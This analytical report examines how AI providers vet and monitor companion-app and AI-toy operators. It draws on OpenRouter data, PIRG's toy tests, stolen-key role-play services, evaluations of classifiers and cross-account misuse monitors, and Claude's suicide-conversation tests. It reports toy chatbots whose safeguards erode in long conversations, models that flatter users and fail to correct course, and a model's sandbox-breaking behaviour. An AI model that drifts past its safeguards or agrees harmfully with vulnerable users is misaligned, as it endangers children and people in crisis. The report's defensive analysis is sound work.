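xAI's experience also points to price. For most of 2025, its traffic on OpenRouter was overwhelmingly programming. In late November, role-play and other uses grew noticeably, at about the time that xAI's model became free in some consumer apps. That model was closed and remained so. Aubakirova and colleagues think the free offer brought in the new users, though they couldn't rule out other causes, such as xAI's rules on content.

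Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest of the three models in the example above, is closed. An operator that cared only about cost could have chosen it and remained subject to Google's filters, and Shapes Inc did use it heavily. Price therefore explains why role-play runs on cheap models better than it explains why so much of it runs on open ones. DeepSeek probably has some other advantage, perhaps its style or fewer refusals.

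Within role-play, nearly 60 percent of tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15.4 percent as adult content. By these labels, a desire to escape rules on sex would directly account for only a minority of the traffic. But the true share of adult content is probably higher, because the labeling system read only the first 1,000 characters, and a persona's opening description can be innocent even when the conversation isn't.

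Aubakirova and colleagues compared all the models on OpenRouter and found that a price 10 percent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But those models differ greatly in quality, and companies writing software will pay for a better one, so the comparison doesn't show what a companion operator would do if Claude's price fell to DeepSeek's. A provider could test this by offering some companion operators a large discount. That experiment would separate the two motives much better than any of the current figures.

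### What neither source counts

Role-play and companionship only partly overlap. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five companion apps, describes AI companionship as including personal advice and emotional support as well as role-play. Some role-play, such as a dragon hunt in a text-adventure game, involves no companion. A lonely person who asks a chatbot for comfort may not be role-playing, and OpenRouter's system might put the request under health, which includes counselling, instead of counting it in the 52 percent.

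OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Fradkin warns that its traffic comes disproportionately from programming and character apps and excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small open models are the ones people most often run themselves, which means much of their use doesn't pass through any router. OpenRouter's figures would also exclude the replies that Chai's own servers generated and the traffic of any operator with a direct contract with OpenAI or Google.

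OpenRouter's *Top Apps* lists only apps that opt in to usage tracking. In OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*, Janitor AI, a site where people create and talk to characters, came first in 2026 with 31.2 billion tokens. Even if that were a single day's use, it would be less than half a percent of OpenRouter's daily traffic in July. Either role-play had become a small part of OpenRouter's business by then, or most role-play traffic came from apps that aren't on the public list.

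The two sources don't obviously agree about Chub AI. The company told the Australian regulator that every model behind its service between July and September 2025 was community fine-tuned. In Fradkin's data from April 2025, it was the fifth-largest public app on OpenRouter, with 17 billion tokens in a week. Chub AI may have changed its models in between, or it may have used OpenRouter to reach community models. Some users may also have connected their own accounts, and the company may not have counted the models they reached as part of its service. In that case, even a compulsory list of an operator's models could omit some that its users were talking to.

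Requests to open-weight models can also be filtered. When a router passes on a request for DeepSeek, the company hosting the model receives the text and could check it, as Chai's partner did with users' messages. A study by He and colleagues showed how much such hosts vary in quality, but it did not measure what each one filters. Open models handled 58 percent of OpenRouter's role-play in late 2025, so at most 58 percent had no provider-side filter, and the true share could be much lower. This limit doesn't apply to companion apps as a whole, because operators that run their own models would raise the unfiltered share and those with direct contracts would lower it, and nobody has published the size of either group.

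## Tests of whether providers know who is using their models

A provider can run a classifier on a companion app's messages without knowing what the app is or who owns it. But to suspend the operator, the provider has to find the right account, and to keep the operator out, it has to recognise the same people when they come back. The few outside tests of how well providers know their customers mostly involve AI toys, which anyone can buy and talk to. Toymakers buy the same API access as companion-app operators.

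### Signing up as a toy company

PIRG, the consumer group that had tested the Kumma bear, then looked at how toymakers get AI models by applying for developer access at five companies. It reported the results in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, on 2 March 2026. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The result for Meta is a little less certain than the others, because NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* leaves Meta off the list of companies that didn't vet.

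PIRG then used Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear for children. Each took less than 15 minutes to build.

Anthropic's question didn't keep the simulated toy off its platform. The press accounts don't report PIRG's answer, and a truthful "yes" might not have led to a refusal. Of the three providers, only Google forbids apps for minors outright, so only the bear on Google's platform would clearly have broken the rules if PIRG had sold it.

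The question still has some use because it gives the provider a list of customers who say they are building for children, which Cross told Futurism she would want if she ran an AI company. If the provider later finds that a customer falsely denied making a toy, it can also close the account for the false answer without first arguing about what the toy said.

PIRG doesn't seem to have tried to hide anything. It signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and most of the providers also had it tick a box to accept their terms. If that name is correct, the providers could have found PIRG by searching their new customers for the word "toy". This reflects worse on the providers, but the test doesn't show how they would do against a company that lied.

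OpenAI replied that its rules on minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. This doesn't contradict PIRG's findings, because a company can ask new customers almost nothing and still monitor them closely afterwards. OpenAI has taken roughly this approach since it stopped reviewing applications in 2022. The published accounts of the test stop once the bear was working, so they can't show whether any provider would have noticed children talking to it.

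The test is also very small. If a provider questioned one in five new customers, a single application would still have an 80 percent chance of going unquestioned. Five applications by one advocacy group also cannot show how many toymakers or companion operators get access without telling the provider what they sell. A more informative test would send each provider many applications with different stated purposes, run simulated children's conversations through the approved accounts, and record how long each provider took to react. Providers could easily run this test themselves.

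PIRG's president, Park (2026), objects to AI companies leaving child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, but a toymaker can use the same companies' models in a toy for three-year-olds. Late in 2026, Cross was still asking AI companies to vet toy developers, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

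### Why it matters what the customer sells

The Alilo Smart AI Bunny is a toy for children aged three and up that sold on Amazon for $84.99. PIRG reported on it in December 2025, a month after reporting on Kumma. Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* reports that in conversations, one of which began with Peppa Pig, the bunny defined "kink" when asked, brought up bondage unprompted and gave tips on choosing a safe word.

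An adult could ask a chatbot the same questions and get the same answers without breaking OpenAI's general usage policies. The answers are harmful because of the listener's age, which a classifier has to infer from the request unless the provider knows what the customer sells.

The request becomes a less reliable indication of who the user is as the conversation gets longer. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, the Alilo bunny and another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, treated the researcher as a child at first but later stopped. The bunny's safeguards started to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. A child could therefore continue a conversation that an older brother had steered towards unsuitable topics.

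A label on the account would still work late in a long conversation. If the provider knew that all of an account's requests came from a toy for small children, it could apply the same strict filter to the first message and the five-hundredth. It could do the same for a companion app with many teenage users. But the provider has to know which account belongs to the toy, and in Alilo's case OpenAI apparently didn't.

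### A bunny with GPT-4o mini on the box

Alilo advertised the bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Ars Technica reported in December 2025 that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain.

That statement falls short of denying that the bunny used OpenAI's model. API requests carry an account's key and can come from servers that don't share an address with the company's website. OpenAI may have searched for accounts registered with an Alilo email address, traffic from Alilo's servers, or both. Neither search would find an account that a contractor opened with its own email address and ran from rented computers.

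Four explanations fit what Alilo and OpenAI have said.

| Explanation | Who receives the child's words | What OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|
| Alilo or a contractor has an OpenAI account under another name | OpenAI | The conversations, but no obvious link to the toy |
| A reseller or router supplies the model | The intermediary and OpenAI | The conversations, perhaps mixed with those of other customers |
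| A cloud company such as Microsoft hosts the model | The cloud company | Normally nothing |
| The claim on the box is false or out of date | Whoever runs the real model | Nothing |

None of these requires Alilo to be hiding from OpenAI, except perhaps the last, where the deception would be aimed at parents. A toymaker may hire a software firm and never learn whose account the firm uses. Buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft is an ordinary arrangement.

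Alilo's parent company is in Shenzhen, and OpenAI doesn't offer its API in mainland China. That gives the company a reason to reach OpenAI's models through an intermediary or a cloud host, but an equally good reason to use a Chinese model and name a better-known one on the packaging. Its location is therefore weak evidence of which model it uses.

OpenAI could investigate further by buying one of the toy bunnies and saying an unusual sentence to it, such as one about a walrus who is afraid of the dentist. It could then search its own traffic for that sentence. A match would identify the account, whatever name it was under. If there were no match, OpenAI could rule out a direct account and probably a reseller, since both send the conversation to OpenAI's servers. It would still need Microsoft's help to check whether the toy used a model hosted on Microsoft's cloud. If the toymaker followed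 OpenAI's zero-retention rule for young children's data, there would be no stored text to search, so OpenAI would have to watch for the sentence as it arrived.

There is no public sign that anybody has resolved the question. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* found the same claim on the box in 2026. The bunny first refused to tell the station's testers where to find matches, but another time it suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove and offered to explain how matches work. The parent company didn't answer the station's questions. When PIRG retested the bunny later that year, the conversation again became sexually explicit after about as long as in 2025, so the bunny doesn't seem to have become any safer, whatever OpenAI did about Alilo in the meantime.

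If the claim on the box was false, OpenAI had no access to withdraw. It could only have objected to the use of its name, which would have changed the packaging but not the model the child was talking to.

Alilo's claim is one of many. PIRG found at least five AI toys online that claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Gadget Review names BubblePal stuffed animals and Miko robots among them. But engineers at Miko's parent company told WSB-TV that they designed the Miko Mini's model from scratch. The two reports may concern different products. Shoppers can't check which model a toy uses, and the number of toys that advertise a model may differ from the number that use it.

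### Paid role-play on stolen accounts

In the explanations for Alilo, someone in the toy's supply chain pays for the model. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, described a worse case in *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), in which criminals ran sexual role-play services for paying subscribers on cloud accounts that belonged to other businesses.

Permiso, a cloud security company, had investigated several break-ins of this kind. The victims had no records of what the intruders did with the models, because Amazon's service stores conversations only if the customer asks it to. Permiso therefore set up a honeypot, a decoy left for criminals to find. The company exposed a key to an Amazon account of its own and recorded the traffic.

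Someone began using the account within minutes. Over two days, a role-play service used it to generate more than 75,000 replies. Almost all the conversations were sexual, and some involved the abuse of children. That many replies would be enough for about 250 sessions a day at Chai's 150 messages a session.

The experiment cost Permiso about $3,500, most of it for those replies. That is nearly 5 cents a reply, or about $7 for a session of 150. A subscription of a few dollars a month couldn't cover that, so the theft may have had as much to do with price as with filters. The operator got free use of an expensive model, and also an account in somebody else's name. Krebs also cites an estimate by another security company, Sysdig, that an attack of this kind could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That estimate assumes nobody notices the attack, so it shouldn't be read as a typical loss.

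A stolen API key is close to the worst case for a provider that relies on knowing its customers. The provider's records may correctly identify the company that owns the account, but that company has never heard of the role-play service using its key. Suspending the account stops the theft but may also shut down the victim's own software, and the service can continue if it has another stolen key.

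Stolen accounts also leave the end user worse off. Suppose a woman tells a companion running on a stolen account that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow, and the provider's system flags the message. Any warning goes to the account's owner, a business that doesn't know she exists. The thieves who run the app are the ones who could show her a crisis line, and they have every reason not to answer the provider.

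One honeypot isn't enough to estimate how common this is. Permiso exposed one key and attracted one service over two days, and a decoy attracts only people who are already looking for keys to steal. Someone used the key so quickly that people are probably searching for keys constantly, but we can't infer from this what share of companion apps run on stolen access. That share could be tiny, since an established operator with investors and an app-store listing would be taking an absurd risk by using stolen keys. Permiso also sells protection against such break-ins, which is a reason for some caution about its statement that attacks on Amazon's AI service had risen sharply over six months, though not about its count of replies.

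When Amazon finds a customer's key exposed online, it warns the customer and restricts what the key can do. These restrictions didn't originally cover its AI service, so the role-play continued even though Amazon had warned Permiso more than once. Amazon extended the restrictions to that service at about the time Krebs published. This seems a sensible fix because it doesn't require anyone to identify the thief, but it helps only when Amazon finds out that a key has leaked.

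In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants, accusing them of using keys stolen from its customers to access OpenAI models on its servers, and of selling that access. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft's account of the case, names four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They allegedly sold tools for making images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities, so this wasn't a companion service. But tracing an account to a person can take just as much work for a companion app. Microsoft needed a court order to seize a website before it could name anyone, and few providers would do that over one small app.

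### Linking the app, the account and the people

To suspend an operator, a provider first has to identify the account that supplies the app. OpenAI seems to have been stuck at this step with Alilo. The provider then has to identify the people who run the app, but a stolen account leads only to the victim. Finally, it has to recognise those people if they open another account, which is one possible way FoloToy could have made its disputed return. An identity check at sign-up helps mainly with this last step, and it doesn't help if the checked account belongs to a reseller or a victim.

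Even people who have a product in hand sometimes can't trace its maker. The BBC tested a talking toy sold in British shops as My Baby Bunny. When the reporter asked what "sexual" meant, the toy replied as if she were suicidal and said "I can't help with killing you". NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested* reports that repeated attempts to trace the makers failed. A provider might do better because it has billing records, but it would first have to work out which of its accounts supplies the toy.

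Shops have different information from model providers. Amazon has each product's listing and knows which seller to pay, so it can remove a product without knowing whose model is inside. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling the Alilo bunny after PIRG's 2026 report, according to WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026). Amazon now says that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

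This did more to keep the bunny away from children than anything OpenAI is known to have done, though it took a year and has gaps. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes Rachel Franz of Fairplay, the children's advocacy group, as saying that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks". AI companions for adults stayed on sale. New York has also banned the sale of AI toys to children for five years, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day. Its law likewise applies to the product, regardless of who supplies the model.

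App stores are in a similar position to Amazon. They know a companion app's name and developer, but not necessarily which model writes its replies. The model provider has the replies but may not know the app's name. If providers required every customer to declare its product's public name, and checked some of those names against store listings, they could catch operators that left their companion out or described it as something else. A declared name would also let a provider answer a parent who asks whether a toy uses its model. Cross told Futurism that people have an interest in knowing which model they are talking to.

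For a provider to know who is using its models through a reseller, the reseller would have to pass along its customers' names. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval, and it could use that process to demand the names. But approving a reseller doesn't by itself identify the reseller's customers. If OpenAI found a dangerous companion app behind an approved reseller that kept no such records, it could cut off the reseller, along with every harmless business that depended on it, or leave the app running while the reseller looked for the right customer.

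## Tests of the safeguards on hosted models

A provider that can't tell which accounts belong to companion apps still receives every message those apps send to its model. It can run classifiers on the messages, look for patterns across accounts, ask customers who they are, and rely on the model's training. The best public tests of these measures concern weapons and hacking, so applying the results to companion apps takes some guesswork.

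### Classifiers and weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had the most thorough public testing. The company writes a "constitution" that sets out what is and isn't allowed, generates artificial conversations from it, and trains classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked requests and another checked replies. The two classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic. But they also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced a replacement.

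*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which works in two stages. While Claude writes a reply, a simple formula called a linear probe scores numbers the model is already computing, which adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, examines the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

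Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests to be refused.

They also paid people to try to break the system. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted as a serious failure if one method got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares the final system with the older design and two intermediate ones.

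| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious failures | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

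The fall in cost is large and easy to believe, but the improvement in security is less certain because there were so few failures. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious failures on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The test is better evidence that such failures are rare than that the new system has fewer of them. The testers found no method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems, although specialists outside the bounty programme later found such methods for the version without the probe.

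The probe reads the model's internal activity, so the design also does not meet one of the main assumptions of Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters.

A low false-alarm rate also makes splitting a user's messages among providers less useful to an operator. In the earlier example, a provider couldn't act on the first flag because a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 87 percent of heavy users every week. At 0.05 percent, someone who sends 200 harmless messages a week has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that week. If the response is mild, such as showing a helpline number, a provider could reasonably act on the first flag, so it would matter much less that other providers received the rest of the user's messages.

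Hiding the product or the company doesn't help much against this kind of classifier either, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But the weapons tests don't measure how well a classifier works when the harm depends on information the operator has removed, such as the user's age.

### No error rates for self-harm

Anthropic still aims its blocking classifiers mainly at dangerous technical knowledge. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. A provider could do the same for companion apps by passing despairing messages to a model it had trained especially well for such conversations.

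Anthropic has a classifier for suicide and self-harm, but it runs on Claude.ai, the company's own chat service. In a post on users' well-being, Anthropic says the classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide. When it finds either, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The post gives no figures for how often the classifier misses someone in danger or flags someone who is fine.

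A user of a companion app built on Claude wouldn't see that banner, because she is using the operator's app. Anthropic could run the classifier on API traffic and send the result to the operator, but the operator would still have to show her something.

OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. It said it was adjusting the thresholds but gave no failure rate, so operators can't tell how much to rely on the classifier. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful check alongside the conversation to avoid delaying replies. The result may come soon enough to decide whether to close an account, but it could come too late to help a user in immediate danger, such as someone asking about pills.

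Public test results seem to be just as scarce for classifiers that look for sexual content involving minors in companion conversations. Claude.ai flags users who say they are under 18, and Anthropic closes their accounts if a review confirms it. Anthropic was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is a minor. But closing Claude.ai accounts doesn't affect teenagers who use another company's companion. Emotional dependence is even harder to detect, because it usually develops over weeks and may not show in any single exchange.

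The missing error rates matter because they determine what a provider can sensibly do with a flag. Suppose one message in 1,000 on a companion app comes from someone in real danger, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those messages while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of its flags would be right. That is acceptable if each flag adds a helpline number below the reply, but not if it stops the conversation, because that would cut off nearly six people for each one in danger.

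Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, warns that chatbot products detect and respond to such risks in "different, often opaque, ways". A shared test would make the products easier to compare. Providers already know how to run this kind of test because they do so for weapons-related risks.

### Harm spread over many messages

Some harm is visible only when many requests are examined together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that examines requests across accounts. A small model first scores how suspicious each new request is. Another program converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and uses the list to group the request with similar earlier ones. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines the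 worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

The test used simulated traffic. Brown and colleagues divided hacking tasks among several accounts and mixed them with ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests. They counted an ordinary conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

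| Ordinary conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts clearly helped and added almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic. But a false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent is high. In a sample of 27,200 ordinary conversations, the monitor would interrupt about 400 and still miss a third of the campaigns. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of innocent traffic grew.

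Six people then had two months and full knowledge of the monitor to try to defeat it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up across separate sessions. As a single conversation grew, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off. This plateau is discouraging for companion apps, where the worrying material often builds up in one very long conversation.

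The method would probably work better for finding operators than for protecting users. Every request from a companion app contains much the same persona, so requests from an operator's different accounts at one provider should end up in the same group. Two users who both say they can't go on may also be grouped together, even though they are unrelated. To notice that one of them is getting worse, the provider needs her earlier messages and has to know that they are hers.

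In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study misuse spread over many identities. They conclude from a proof and experiments that monitoring can't reliably stop it at an acceptable rate of false alarms without further evidence or control, such as a dependable way to link those identities.

Researchers are still deciding how to score such monitors. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes a "harm window", so that a monitor gets no credit for a flag that comes too early or too late. Companion apps need this kind of scoring because a monitor would be useless if it flagged every user on the first day, even though it would catch everyone in danger, or if it recognised a suicidal conversation only the following week.

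### Finding 24,000 linked accounts

Distillation means training a model on the replies of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic prohibits other AI companies from copying Claude this way. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. According to Just Security, OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee.

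Anthropic says it linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies that had seen the same people on their platforms. Some of the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to particular researchers. Moonshot's mix of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

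The size of these campaigns suggests that a provider could find a companion operator in the same way, by linking its accounts, even if the app is fairly small. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 150 messages a session, DeepSeek's total would equal 1,000 companion sessions, about four days' traffic for the role-play service that used Permiso's stolen key.

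But Anthropic had strong reasons to look. The accused companies were copying its main product, and it used the case to argue for export controls on computer chips. A companion app that encourages a few thousand people to depend on it doesn't threaten Anthropic's business in the same way. The accused companies' requests were also unusually repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. A companion app's persona is just as repetitive, but the app's users write about all kinds of subjects.

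The post also covers only the campaigns that Anthropic found, so we don't know how many linked accounts the company missed and have no detection rate to compare with the classifiers' rates. Anthropic is the only source for the attributions, though naming three companies without good evidence would be a serious legal and commercial risk.

Finding the accounts didn't keep the customers out, because resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with unrelated customers' requests mixed in. Still, each replacement takes money and effort, and a companion operator can spare less of both than a large AI company. Repeated bans would also interrupt the companion app, which may matter more to an operator with paying users than to a company collecting training data.

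Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. This kind of sharing would defeat an operator who splits traffic among providers. But sharing signs of fraud is much easier to justify than sharing that a particular user is suicidal. Providers would need a very good reason, and probably the user's consent, to disclose that.

### Identity checks and user labels

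Providers can ask more of customers when they offer something in return. Help Net Security reports that organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser restrictions on hacking and biology than Fable, through verification programmes for those fields. Similarly, a companion-app operator that named its app and explained how it handled users in crisis might get permission for milder romantic content that the filters would otherwise interrupt. This would give honest operators a reason to come forward. A question at sign-up offers no such benefit and mostly gives dishonest operators a reason to lie.

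These programmes seem to have no published error rates, so it is hard to say how often they approve the wrong applicant. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts for distillation most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since strengthened the checks on all three. An operator may also change its product after passing a check, so verification needs occasional follow-up, perhaps by someone who downloads the app and talks to the companion for an hour.

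End-user identifiers let a provider see that several warnings in a week came from the same person. But they help only if the operator supplies them truthfully, no matter how good the provider's classifier is.

The provider can partly check these labels against the conversation history in each request. If the same conversation arrives under two labels, at least one is probably wrong. To notice this, the provider would have to keep the text or a fingerprint of it, which a zero-retention contract may not allow. The provider could still check each request as it arrived, but it would have no record of earlier warnings unless the contract let it keep a simple count.

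Sales through cloud companies leave another gap. Anthropic found that resellers spread their accounts across its own API and other companies' clouds. The cloud company may then have the billing records and logs, while the model's developer knows what behaviour to look for. The indicators that Anthropic shares with clouds could help, at least with fraud.

Relatives and friends sometimes notice that something is wrong before any software detects it. Anthropic has an internal procedure for safety concerns raised by users or other people, which includes judging how specific and immediate a risk of suicide is. If a man uses Claude.ai, his worried sister would know to contact Anthropic. If he uses a companion app with another company's name, she would have no reason to think of Anthropic, and even if she called, Anthropic might not find his conversations unless they were truthfully labeled.

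### The model's own training

Trained behaviour shapes every reply the model writes, whether or not the provider knows who the customer is. It therefore applies equally to an account under a false name, a reseller's customer or a single message that an operator has separated from the rest.

Anthropic published three tests of how Claude responds to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. The first used single messages, and the second used longer artificial conversations. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, which users had sent in as feedback, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The older models had handled some of these conversations badly.

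| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Continuing an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which Anthropic judged the response appropriate. Claude hardly ever refused harmless questions about suicide in these tests, so it didn't get its high scores by avoiding the subject.

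If each reply has an independent 98.6 percent chance of being appropriate, the woman who sends eight risky messages in a week has an 89 percent chance of getting eight appropriate replies. That chance stays the same if the operator divides her messages among four providers with equally well-trained models, whereas the three-flag rule in the earlier example failed completely when messages were divided this way. If some of the models were less well trained, she would be worse off, because some of her messages would go to the weakest one.

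The single-message scores probably overstate how safe the models are in companion apps. Opus 4.1 did well on single messages but badly in longer conversations, and companion users have very long conversations. The third test is also closer to a companion app because the history an operator sends may include another model's replies. If a badly trained model spent last month agreeing that the user was a burden to her family, a hosted model that takes over today will read those replies as its own. Anthropic notes that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already, which makes it harder for them to change direction. On this evidence, Opus 4.5 can usually change direction despite that tendency, while Opus 4.1 usually can't.

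Newer models haven't improved steadily. According to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model scored 94 percent on longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, while Opus 4.6 scored 64 percent. The summary attributes the gain to updated graders that checked whether Claude referred people to crisis support, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the ones in the table. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model's mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

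In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi similarly saw no improvement on OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm. He also pointed out that they record only whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy. They therefore don't show whether a compliant reply helped the user.

### Instructions that the operator writes

Anthropic ran its three tests without a system prompt, to see how the model behaves by itself. A companion app always has one, and the operator may use it to tell the model to be a devoted boyfriend who never breaks character. The tests don't show how much of the 86 percent would remain with a prompt like that.

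The problems with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much a system prompt can matter, because Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic says the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt also improved its handling of these requests.

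Those repairs don't reach a companion app, because the operator writes its own system prompt. Anthropic publishes the Claude.ai instructions, so an operator could copy the passages on suicide and self-harm. An operator that doesn't know about them, or thinks they would spoil the persona, gets the model without the repair. A provider that wants its safeguards to work for other companies' users therefore has to train the improvement into the model or add its own instructions to every API request. Adding instructions would cost a little more per reply and would sometimes conflict with the persona, but in a crisis they should override it.

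Few independent tests have examined companion personas on hosted models. PIRG's tests of Kumma and other AI toys come closest, but they varied the persona, conversation length and model all at once. They show that trained behaviour can fail when a model adopts a persona, but not how much of the failure the persona causes.

A better experiment would run the same suicidal conversations through one model with no system prompt, with the provider's own prompt, and with the persona from a popular companion app. Researchers could then remove mentions of the user's age or earlier suicide attempt and measure what changed. This would need no confidential information, and a provider could do it in an afternoon.

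Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, has assessed Claude's own app, which has no companion persona. It found that Claude gives crisis resources when users show signs of suicidal thoughts or a serious mental health emergency, but concluded that teenagers shouldn't rely on it for emotional support. It thinks a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to a person who can help. Companion-app operators have even more reason to keep their companions listening, because listening is the service they sell.

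Missing context weakens trained behaviour much as it weakens a classifier. If a user who once attempted suicide writes that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow, and the operator passes the message on, a well-trained model will probably respond well without knowing about the attempt. But if she writes only that she has finally sorted out her paperwork and feels calm, the attempt could change what that means, and a model that doesn't know about it may congratulate her.

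Training seems to protect people least well against a companion that agrees with them too much. Anthropic also asked newer models to continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have told users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those for suicide, because Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad earlier replies. Anthropic still sees plenty of room for improvement, and believes the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. Companion operators want as much warmth as they can get. Eliza agreed with almost everything Pierre wrote, and a modern hosted model with a loving persona might still agree too readily, even if it handled an open mention of suicide far better.

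Even a good reply passes through the operator's server, which can change or block it before it reaches the user. Because training makes the model likely to include a helpline number, an operator who wants to leave it out will probably have to remove it deliberately, which is harder to excuse than never having had one.

### Whether strict filters drive operators away

One objection to all of these measures is that operators may respond to stricter safeguards by moving to models that have none, which could leave their users less protected than before.

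Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's action against Project December left Samantha on weaker models with no outside monitoring, and Latitude used its own models for requests that OpenAI's filter rejected. On OpenRouter, closed models' share of role-play fell sharply during 2025. Companion operators can also switch models easily.

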